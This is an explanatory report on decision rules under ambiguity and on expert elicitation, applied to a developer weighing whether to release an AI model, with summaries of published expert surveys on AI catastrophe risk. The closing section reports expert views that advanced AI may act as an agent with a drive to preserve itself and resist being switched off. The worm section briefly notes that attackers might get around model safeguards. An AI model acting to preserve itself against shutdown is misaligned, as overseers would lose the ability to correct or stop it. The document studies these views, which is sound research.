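Alpha-maxmin also ignores everything between the two extremes. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two policies that do about equally well in the best case and about equally badly in the worst, but one does much better under moderate assumptions. Most people would prefer that policy, but alpha-maxmin could select the other if it were slightly better at the extremes. The worst-case rule has the same fault. Alpha-maxmin is also harder to compute than the worst-case rule when α is strictly between 0 and 1, according to *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013).

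### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The *smooth ambiguity model* is the 2005 rule by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji that weights each distribution by how likely it is to be correct. In terms of losses, the score of an action is

sum over all distributions i of w_i × φ(expected loss of a under P_i)

Here w_i is the weight on P_i, and φ rises ever more steeply, so distributions with a high expected loss influence the choice more than their weights alone would imply. If φ is a straight line, the rule minimises expected loss under the linear pool. If φ is a power function, the choice approaches the worst-case rule's choice as the exponent grows without limit.

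The release example shows how much φ matters. With equal weights on the five experts, the scores are:

| Action | Average squared expected loss | Average cubed expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 8,600 | 1,626,800 |
| Release with safeguards | 1,211 | 73,202 |
| Hold back | 1,600 | 64,000 |

Squaring favours safeguards and cubing favours holding back.

Unlike the worst-case rule, this model lets the developer use the judgement that expert 5 has only a one-in-fifty chance of being right, so expert 5 still influences the decision but no longer determines it alone. If the developer divides the remaining weight equally among the other experts, the average cubed expected loss from releasing with safeguards falls to about 12,500, below the 64,000 for holding back, so the developer releases with safeguards.

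The weights are hard to get, as Farber pointed out, and φ is hard to specify too. If the developer adds 100 to every loss in the example, perhaps to count money already spent on training, the cubed version switches from holding back to safeguards. No other rule covered so far would be affected by a cost that is the same whatever the developer does. An exponential φ avoids this problem, but then the choice can depend on the units of loss unless the developer rescales φ to match. Dembo and colleagues met a related difficulty in their experiment. The model's ambiguity parameter and its scale of utility appear only as a product, so choices alone can't separate them.

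### Penalties instead of a boundary

*Variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini derived from their weaker version of certainty independence, replace the sharp boundary of the ambiguity set with a penalty. An action's score is

maximum over all P of [expected loss of a under P − c(P)]

where c(P) is larger for less believable distributions. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, show how the worst-case rule fits in: c is zero for every distribution in the set and infinite for every other. A common gentler choice is to make c grow with the distance from a reference distribution, the decision maker's single best guess.

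Suppose the developer's best guess is the panel's average, 5.62%, and it still considers only probabilities from 0.1% to 20%. The penalty is 0.2 times the square of the distance from 5.62% in percentage points. The worst case for releasing with safeguards is a probability of about 13%, because beyond that point the penalty rises faster than the expected loss. That option scores 38.1, just under the 40 for holding back, so the developer releases with safeguards. If the multiplier is 0.1, releasing with safeguards scores 49.3 and the developer holds back.

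A penalty avoids the sudden change at the set's boundary, where a barely credible estimate goes from determining the choice to being ignored. But the developer has to choose a whole penalty function instead of a boundary, and it is difficult to see what evidence could favour a value of 0.2 over 0.1.

### Robust satisficing

Analysts who work on long-term policy often look for an action that does acceptably well across a wide range of assumptions, rather than the best one. This is called *robust satisficing*. It is closely associated with Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation that runs computer models under many combinations of assumptions. One early study compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 such combinations.

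To apply the rule to an ambiguity set, the developer sets a threshold for acceptable expected loss and takes the action that meets it over the largest share of the set. With a threshold of 30, release is acceptable for p up to 3% (15% of the range), safeguards are acceptable up to 6.7% (33%), and holding back is never acceptable, so the developer chooses safeguards. With a threshold of 50, holding back is acceptable across the whole range, so the developer holds back. With a threshold below about 14, the developer chooses plain release.

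Mogensen and Thorstad are sympathetic to the rule but have several doubts. One is whether it implicitly assigns probabilities to the values of p. To say that safeguards are acceptable over 33% of the range, the developer has to measure the range, and a measure that treats all values of p alike looks very much like a claim that they are equally likely. If it is, the developer has a single probability after all, 10.05%, and can minimise expected loss.

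They suggest the reply that a measure on the set is a probability only if exactly one distribution in the set is right, and someone might hold that the evidence supports the whole set but no single member of it. They aren't sure how convincing this is, particularly since people who recommend robust satisficing often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a right answer. A developer who asked five experts to estimate p will probably find the reply hard to use.

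Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" when an older rule, Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, chooses the action that is *best* over the largest share of the set. Holding back is best over 50% of the range, safeguards over 43% and release over 7%, so the domain criterion chooses holding back. They answer by comparing each distribution to a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter picks one candidate, so similar candidates split the vote. If the developer lists two slightly different ways of holding back, and each is best over half of the range above 10%, they get about 25% each and the rule chooses safeguards. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where voters can support every candidate they find acceptable, so near-copies don't split the vote.

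That defence works only if the threshold is fixed. Robust Decision Making usually defines "good enough" as low regret, so adding or removing an option can change which actions qualify, as it can with minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. An outcome that destroys civilisation is a catastrophe even if every alternative was equally bad. They concede that some other voting method might be better than approval voting, and think this is the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule.

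The threshold is a value judgement that strongly affects which action is chosen. In the release example, the choice depends entirely on whether a loss of 40 is tolerable, and asking that is close to asking directly whether the developer should hold the model back.

### Caution about outcomes and caution about distributions

All of these rules measure an action by its expected loss under each distribution. But someone can be cautious even when the probabilities are known. Suppose all five experts had answered 5% and the developer was sure of that figure. Safeguards would have the lowest expected loss, 25. A developer who cares mostly about bad outcomes might instead judge each action by its average loss in the worst quarter of cases. Serious harm makes up a fifth of those cases, so the average loss with safeguards is 70, and the developer holds back even though there is no ambiguity.

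This kind of average is called *conditional value at risk*, or expected shortfall, and banks use it to measure market risk. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, show that averaging it across distributions can make an action look better when experts disagree. If two equally credible experts both say 10%, the average loss from plain release in the worst tenth of cases is 1000 for each of them. If one says 0% and the other says 20%, it is 0 for one and 1000 for the other, which averages to 500, so release looks half as bad only because the experts disagree. Van Oosten and Wang avoid this by using the weights on the distributions and the decision maker's aversion to ambiguity to build an ambiguity set, then taking the worst case over it. With two states, the set is a range of probabilities that widens as the aversion increases.

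Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, propose a rule for machine learning with a separate setting for each kind of caution. One number, τ, fixes how much of the tail of bad outcomes counts. The other fixes how plausible a distribution must be to enter the set. For a single decision, the idea amounts to scoring each action as

maximum over all P in C of the average loss in the worst share τ of outcomes under P

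When τ = 1, the whole range of outcomes counts, and the rule is the worst-case rule. As τ approaches zero, only the worst outcome the set allows matters. If the set contains only one distribution, only caution about outcomes remains.

A simulated driving task shows why someone might want both settings. A short route across hazardous ground is better on average than a safe detour, but it ends in a crash about 27% of the time. The software learns about the hazard from a limited number of past observations. A version that used its single best estimate and looked only at average reward always took the short route. A second version was cautious about outcomes but still relied on its best estimate. It took the short route as long as the data contained no crashes, because it estimated the chance of a crash at zero. Löhr and colleagues' version, which was cautious about both the outcomes and the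 estimate, never crashed. This is a toy task, but a developer whose model has caused no serious harm in testing could realistically make the second version's mistake.

### The rules compared

Dropping expert 5 would change the worst-case choice from holding back to safeguards. Keeping expert 5 but switching to minimax regret would do the same, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of experts. Expected loss and the smooth model use the five experts' answers with equal weights, while all the other rules in the table use the range from 0.1% to 20%.

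| Rule | What the developer must add | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Weights | Safeguards |
| Worst-case rule | Nothing | Hold back |
| Maximality | Nothing | Any of the three |
| Minimax regret | A fixed list of options | Safeguards (hold back if plain release is banned) |
| Alpha-maxmin | Pessimism weight α | Release below 0.07, safeguards up to 0.50, hold back above |
| Smooth ambiguity model | Weights and φ | Safeguards if squared, hold back if cubed |
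| Variational preferences | Penalty function | Safeguards with multiplier 0.2, hold back with 0.1 |
| Robust satisficing | Acceptable loss and a measure on the range | Release below about 14, safeguards up to 40, hold back from 40 to 70 |
| Domain criterion | A measure on the range | Hold back |
| Worst case of the tail average | Tail share τ | Hold back for every τ |

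## How experts are asked for probabilities and for their doubts

Every rule in the table starts from the experts' answers, and so far each expert has given the developer a single number. That number doesn't show how sure the expert is or how they understood the question. Researchers have developed structured procedures, known as *expert elicitation*, for finding out both. These have mostly been used in fields such as medicine, ecology and nuclear safety, where people also have to decide before they have good data.

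### A probability for each action

"How likely is this model to cause serious harm?" is a bad question because the answer depends on what the developer does. One expert might assume the developer will release the model without safeguards, while another assumes it will add them.

Misreading an expert's answer can change the decision. Suppose safeguards halve the probability of harm, and an expert answers 15%. If the expert meant a release without safeguards, the probability with safeguards is 7.5%. The expected loss of releasing with safeguards is then 32.5, and the developer should do so. If the expert was already assuming safeguards, that expected loss is 55, and the developer should hold back.

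The developer therefore needs a probability for each action, including holding the model back, because a competitor might release a similar model anyway. The release example ignores this possibility.

Stating the condition can be difficult too. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, an online discussion, one commenter considers asking for the probability of AI catastrophe if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, but objects that nobody will build it that way. An expert's answer is only useful if the condition describes something that somebody might do.

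### Delphi and IDEA

In the *Delphi method*, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. They have no other contact, which limits the influence of confident or senior members. After several rounds the answers should converge. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, report that consensus has no established definition. For single values, researchers have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus.

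Delphi panels often produce single numbers, but the European Food Safety Authority has a version that produces full probability distributions. The analyst combines the answers mathematically after a fixed number of rounds, so nobody has to judge whether the experts have reached agreement. In one study that used it, three melanoma specialists estimated how many patients would develop certain metastases. They saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, then revised their own.

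The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion and asks for more than one number. Each expert privately gives four answers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the low and high values.

Experts give their bounds before their best guess so that they don't stay too close to the guess. They then discuss the anonymous answers with a facilitator and privately revise their own. They don't have to agree, and the analyst combines the revised answers.

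In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure with questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people answered the first round and 58 stayed for the second. The discussion exposed some clear mistakes. One participant was wrong about where the reef was. Another had put the density of a coral-eating starfish at 60 per survey tow, then looked at the data again and changed the answer to 0.6, when the true figure was 0.14.

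Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from asking people twice. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, which suggests that a developer can't safely discard expert 1 or expert 5 because of their CVs.

### Sheffield and Cooke

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF. According to the University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty*, the organisers first collect the relevant evidence, and the experts then make their judgements before seeing anyone else's. An expert can divide the possible values into bands and give each band a probability, or can give *quantiles*. For a 90% quantile, for example, the expert gives a value and thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is below it.

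The group then discusses its differences with a facilitator. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The result is one full probability distribution. Oakley writes in *Expert elicitation* that part of the challenge is constructing a full distribution from a few simple judgements. The SHELF software does this by fitting a curve.

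Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow. This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants an ambiguity set, because the discussion may remove the disagreement that the set should represent. The developer should at least keep each expert's distribution from before the discussion.

Roger Cooke's method, also called the *classical model*, doesn't require the experts to interact. Along with the questions of interest, they answer test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will learn later. They give quantiles for every quantity, typically the 5%, 50% and 95%.

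Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call this treating experts as statistical hypotheses. If an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above the highest. For 20 test questions, that means about 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers.

Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 62% of the time, according to the method's statistical test, so this expert scores 0.62 for accuracy. A second expert gives ranges that are much too narrow and gets 6, 4, 4 and 6, which scores about one in a million. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, and the product determines the expert's weight. The second expert ends up with almost no influence, despite the narrow ranges.

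Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies which found that such weights can improve a group's judgements. But Soares and colleagues point out that good test questions can be hard to find, and that the weights may favour an expert who is well informed but biased.

### Turning an answer into a constraint

The meaning of an interval around p depends on what kind of probability p is. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that a probability can be either a degree of belief or a relative frequency. "I'm 80% sure that p is between 1% and 5%" is a strange thing to say about one's own degree of belief, but it makes sense if p is an unknown frequency, such as the share of releases like this one that would end in serious harm. The expert then has a distribution over the possible values of p, and their probability of harm from this release is the average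 of that distribution.

Each kind of answer limits what that distribution can be:

| Answer | Typical method | What the answer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| A point: 2% | Delphi | The average, if the expert means it as one |
| An interval: 1% to 5%, with 80% confidence | IDEA | 80% of the distribution lies between 1% and 5% |
| Quantiles: 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of 1%, 2% and 5% | Cooke | The four bands contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the distribution |
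| A fitted curve | SHELF | The whole distribution |

Suppose expert 3, whose best guess is 2%, gives the interval in the table. To find the highest probability of harm that fits this answer, the developer puts the 80% at the top of the interval. The expert hasn't said where the other 20% goes, so the developer puts it at p = 100%:

highest probability of harm = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%

Putting the 80% at the bottom of the interval and the rest at zero gives the lowest probability, 0.8%. The interval on its own therefore allows anything from 0.8% to 24%. Under the worst-case rule, the developer would hold back, although expert 3's best guess favours safeguards.

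A tighter bound requires an assumption about the missing 20%. If the developer assumes that p can't exceed 20%, the highest answer on the panel, the upper bound falls to 8% and the developer releases with safeguards. If the assumed maximum is above 30%, the developer still holds the model back.

Hemming and colleagues rescale intervals with a different assumption. Their participants chose their own confidence levels, so they stretched or shrank every interval to 80% to make the answers comparable:

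new upper bound = best guess + (old upper bound − best guess) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

The lower bound is calculated the same way. If the developer used this formula to stretch expert 3's interval to 100% confidence, it would run from 0.75% to 5.75%. The worst-case rule would then select safeguards, but that result would depend on p being no higher than 5.75%, a limit expert 3 never gave. Hemming and colleagues used the formula mainly to help the discussion, and participants could correct the result if it didn't match their beliefs.

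They also note that IDEA's four questions don't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode. If expert 3's 2% is a mean, the probability of harm is 2% and the interval doesn't affect expected loss. If it is a median, the upper bound on that probability is still 22.5%.

A few more questions can narrow the range considerably. With the three quantiles in the table, expert 3's upper bound is 12.9%. If the expert adds that p has only a 1% chance of exceeding 15%, the upper bound drops to 5.25% and the lower bound is 1.8%. Safeguards are best throughout that range. The upper tail is therefore the most useful thing to ask expert 3 about, but the expert probably has the least evidence there.

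Fitting a smooth curve to the quantiles would avoid the extra question. Common curves give an average probability a little under 3%, but the choice of curve then determines how likely the extreme values are.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

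Lohn illustrates the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The *plausibility* is 4/6, because the three sides you haven't seen might also have stars. The gap between them, 3/6, measures your ignorance and here equals the share of sides you haven't seen. If you had to name one probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

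An expert's answers can take the same form. C is the expert's certainty that harm will occur, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one.

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Lohn calculates the corresponding probability as C/(C + N), which doesn't depend on the ignorance I, so very different states of knowledge can give the same figure. An expert who says 25% might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0. Another might have C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, but a developer who hears only "25%" can't tell which of the two gave it.

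Belief and plausibility can sometimes serve as the bounds of an ambiguity set, as with the die, where the true chance of a star must lie between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn warns that this doesn't always work, particularly after an analyst has combined conflicting evidence from several sources.

Even with one expert, the worst-case rule makes the decision very sensitive to ignorance. Plausibility is at least as large as I, so anyone who reports more than 10% ignorance pushes the top of the range above the threshold for holding back. Suppose expert 1, the least worried person on the panel, puts the probability of harm at 0.1% but also reports ignorance of 0.5. The plausibility of harm is then 50.05%, so the developer holds the model back on this report alone.

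Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly large plausibilities and lead to stronger policy. That may be reasonable, but an expert would struggle to justify reporting ignorance of 0.5 rather than 0.05. Lohn accepts that these numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable and that analysts have less practice with them than with probabilities. The extra questions are probably more useful for understanding why experts disagree than for setting the ends of the range.

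### Narrow questions or one broad question

The developer could ask directly for the probability of serious harm, or ask about each step leading to it and calculate the overall probability from the answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They divide the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Experts answer IDEA's four questions for each part, assuming that a particular test task is the hardest one the AI model can reliably solve. The analysts fit distributions to the answers and combine them in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events and the probabilities that connect them.

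Experts can more easily agree on what a narrow question means. The answers also show where their estimates differ, and other experts can check them. Murray and colleagues falsified three estimates in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. The expert's comments on all three were closer to the original estimates than to the false ones. This was a very small test, and the expert knew that some values might be false, but a similar check would be hard to run on a single broad estimate.

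The main argument for asking a broad question is that the model connecting the narrow ones may be wrong. Experts could agree about every step and still disagree about the overall probability because they don't accept the model. An analyst who asked only the narrow questions would then report agreement that doesn't exist, and the ambiguity set would be too small. An expert answering a broad question can also allow for things the model leaves out, such as an increase in the number of attackers once attacks are profitable.

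Assumptions about how the steps depend on each other can greatly change the estimated probability of harm. Suppose harm requires three events, each with a probability of 30%. If they are independent, the probability of harm is 2.7% and the developer releases with safeguards, but if they always happen together, it is 30% and the developer holds back. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. But they still treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. They also leave out a term for unknown routes to harm.

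Narrow questions also take a lot of time. Experts can spend up to a month of part-time work on one risk model, which covers only one scenario. A developer with enough time should probably ask both kinds of question. If the calculated total is 3% and the same experts say 12% when asked directly, the developer has good reason to keep both figures in the ambiguity set until someone can explain the difference.

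### Overconfidence and missing test questions

Experts' intervals are often too narrow. In the reef study, 80% intervals contained the truth only about 69% of the time in the first round. After discussion and revision, the groups' combined intervals contained it 77% of the time. Hemming and colleagues had let participants choose their own confidence levels because earlier research had found that this reduces overconfidence.

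If expert 3 were as overconfident as the reef participants in the first round, 31% of the distribution would lie outside the interval instead of 20%. The upper bound with no further assumptions would then rise from 24% to about 34%. But the developer can't infer how overconfident AI experts are from reef forecasts, and would need a record of those experts' past answers to correct for it properly.

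Cooke's test questions are supposed to provide that record. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that checking experts is difficult because people turn to them when other data don't exist. Some fields do have closely related data. In a study of antibiotic resistance that Soares and colleagues describe, experts forecast future resistance rates, and the ten test questions were about the same rates in earlier periods. A kind of harm that has never happened has no earlier rates to use in test questions.

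AI experts could instead predict how much a model will help attackers in experiments, or how the number of reported cyberattacks will change. Murray and colleagues suggest both as ways to check their risk models. Accurate predictions would be some evidence of good judgement, but an expert could forecast ordinary cybercrime well and still be badly wrong about a catastrophe.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable for governments to use. The lack of relevant questions on which to test forecasters is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but a weaker reason to ignore the experts altogether, because the developer still has to choose an action.

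Waiting for a track record wouldn't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose 50 comparable releases all passed without serious harm. The probability of that outcome is 95% under expert 1's estimate and 36% under expert 3's, so even that record would leave both estimates credible.

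## What expert panels have said about AI risks

Researchers have asked hundreds of experts about harm from AI. Their questions were mostly about AI in general, so a developer deciding on one release can't take a value of p from these studies. The studies do show how much experts disagree when questioned carefully, and how much of that disagreement comes from the questions.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

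A team at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the broadest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

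Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm the study treats as comparable, such as global democratic collapse. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further AI-specific precautions. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

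On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm and inequality.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval for the average | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
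| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

These intervals show how precisely the study measured the average, so they are unsuitable as ambiguity sets. An average can be precise even when the experts disagree widely. With four times as many experts and the same amount of disagreement, the intervals would be half as wide.

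The intervals do allow a rough estimate of the disagreement, though, because the uncertainty of an average depends on the spread of the answers and on how many there are. On this panel, 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them answered,

standard deviation between experts ≈ (26.4 − 16.9) ÷ (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

At least one expert must have put the probability of catastrophe above 50%, because answers between 0% and 50% could not be this spread out around an average of 21.5%. Many answers were probably close to zero. (If only 80 people answered, the standard deviation would be about 22 points.) Saeri and colleagues likewise say that experts "diverge sharply" on this probability. They found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment, than about risks like cybercrime.

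The individual answers are public, and they would make a much better ambiguity set than the averages. Each expert's five numbers form a probability distribution over five levels of harm. A regulator could assign a loss to each level, calculate the expected loss under every expert's distribution, and take the highest. The two scenarios correspond roughly to a government's choice between taking no further action and taking some.

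These probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each of them rated the risks closest to their own work. The format may also have raised the estimates, because someone who spreads whole points over five levels can't answer 0.1% and can easily put a token 5 points on the worst level. Even with mitigations, the average probability of the worst level was at least 5% for all 24 risks. That seems high for a risk such as exposure to toxic content, since the worst level means harm on the scale of a million deaths.

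A regulator also can't add the 24 probabilities together, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study didn't include a question about the probability of at least one catastrophe.

### Cyberattacks, one step at a time

Studies of cyberattacks address much narrower questions. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts about a single step of an attack on a large company. They used Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team needed.

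In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts looked at five exercises that had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest an AI model could solve and estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware. The organisers told them that the group's chance without AI was 25%.

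Seven experts answered every question. On average, they thought the models of the time would raise the group's chance to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second range is presumably more relevant now.

Murray and colleagues report that the experts disagreed widely. They averaged the answers before calculating intervals, so individual experts probably differed by more than the intervals suggest. They also gave every expert the same 25% baseline, which ruled out disagreement about the baseline itself. But some of the disagreement wasn't real, because two experts had misread the question. Murray and colleagues excluded their answers after discussions confirmed the mistake. On such a small panel, two misreadings could account for much of the apparent disagreement.

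The pilot supports a set of probabilities for only one step, and the developer has to supply the rest. If successful malware leads to serious harm 10% of the time, the range of 40% to 65% becomes a range for p of 4% to 6.5%, and the worst-case rule selects release with safeguards. If the figure is 20%, the range for p is 8% to 13%, and the developer holds the model back.

A later and larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts made estimates for one kind, and language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when the AI was supposed to have mastered a harder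 task. A developer seeking their estimates for an unusually capable new model would therefore get the least agreement.

Disagreement about quantities is a serious problem for the worst-case rule because, unlike a probability, a quantity has no natural upper limit. Suppose two experts put an attack's chance of success at 40% and 65%, and the number of attackers at 10 and 100. The first disagreement changes the expected damage by a factor of 1.6 and the second by a factor of 10. The release example leaves out disagreement about quantities by fixing the losses. A set built from the nine models would have to contain distributions over the amount of damage, and its worst member would probably come from the expert who expected the most attackers or the most damaging attacks.

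Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They published the numbers mainly so that other experts could say which ones they dispute, and a developer could sensibly start by using them for the same purpose.

### Worms, and whether safeguards would help

A developer also needs to know how much difference its safeguards would make. Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked about this directly in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers worms that spread between computers by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

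Between July 2025 and January 2026, cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, took part in a survey with 17 to 21 respondents per wave. They compared two situations. In one, AI doesn't improve any further. In the other, access to the best AI models lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an "elite exploit" within three months. An elite exploit gives an attacker control of widely used software without the victim having to click on anything. By default, respondents assumed that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards.

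In the second situation, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti agreed with the median expert and the median superforecaster on the order of magnitude.

That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two groups can have the same median even if the answers within each group range from 1% to 50%. Halstead and Righetti also found strong disagreement, within and between the groups, about how willing states would be to launch such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The study better supports a set with one distribution per respondent than a set made from the medians, which would leave out all of this disagreement. Halstead and Righetti say the figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

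Respondents then assessed two policies. Under the first, a company would keep its model behind its own service, with safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests. Under the second, it would give trusted defenders access four months before letting everyone download the model. The median respondent in each group thought both policies would reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Some said skilled attackers would get around the safeguards. Others doubted that four months was long enough for defenders, or thought that releasing the model to everyone afterwards would cancel most of the benefit.

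A developer with this kind of data should keep each expert's answers together. Suppose safeguards reduce the probability of harm from p to kp, so that releasing with safeguards has an expected loss of 10 + 300kp. The five experts' values of k range from 0.3 to 0.9. If the developer records p and k as separate ranges, the worst case combines p = 20% with k = 0.9. This gives an expected loss of 64, so the developer holds the model back.

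But perhaps expert 5, who says 20%, also thinks the safeguards work very well and gives a k of 0.3, while expert 4, who says 5%, gives 0.9. Expert 5's expected loss from releasing with safeguards is 28, expert 4's is 23.5, and nobody else's is above 16. The developer should then release with safeguards. The two separate ranges led to the opposite choice because they allowed a combination that nobody on the panel believes.

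### Deaths on a global scale

The questions so far are about events that have happened before or might happen within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters several times a year, also asks about much larger disasters. In May and June 2026 it asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

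| Median answer | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, with no assumption about progress | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The figures for slow and rapid progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the others from the Greek news site Insider.gr, which took them from Bloomberg. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

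These figures are all medians, so they support only a very narrow ambiguity set. If a developer used 0.88% and 2% as the ends of a range for 2050, the range would describe only the difference between typical members of two groups. Half of the experts gave 2% or more, and the median doesn't show how much more.

Earlier surveys of the same panel give an idea of what is missing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) divided the variation in the experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Across all the questions, each accounted for about half of the variation.

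An expert's own uncertainty can go into that expert's distribution as ordinary risk, because the expert has given probabilities for it. But nobody has given probabilities for which expert is right, so the developer needs a set of distributions. If that set included every possible distribution over the outcomes that any expert thought possible, the developer would be discarding the probabilities the experts gave.

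### Tools or agents

Some public figures are much further apart than these medians. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A set that included both estimates would be almost the same as the set of all distributions, so the developer in the release example would always hold back.

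To find the reasons for such differences, Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than giving probabilities, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that humans can control. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. People in the other cluster expect advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself.

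Professional groups differed along the same lines. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

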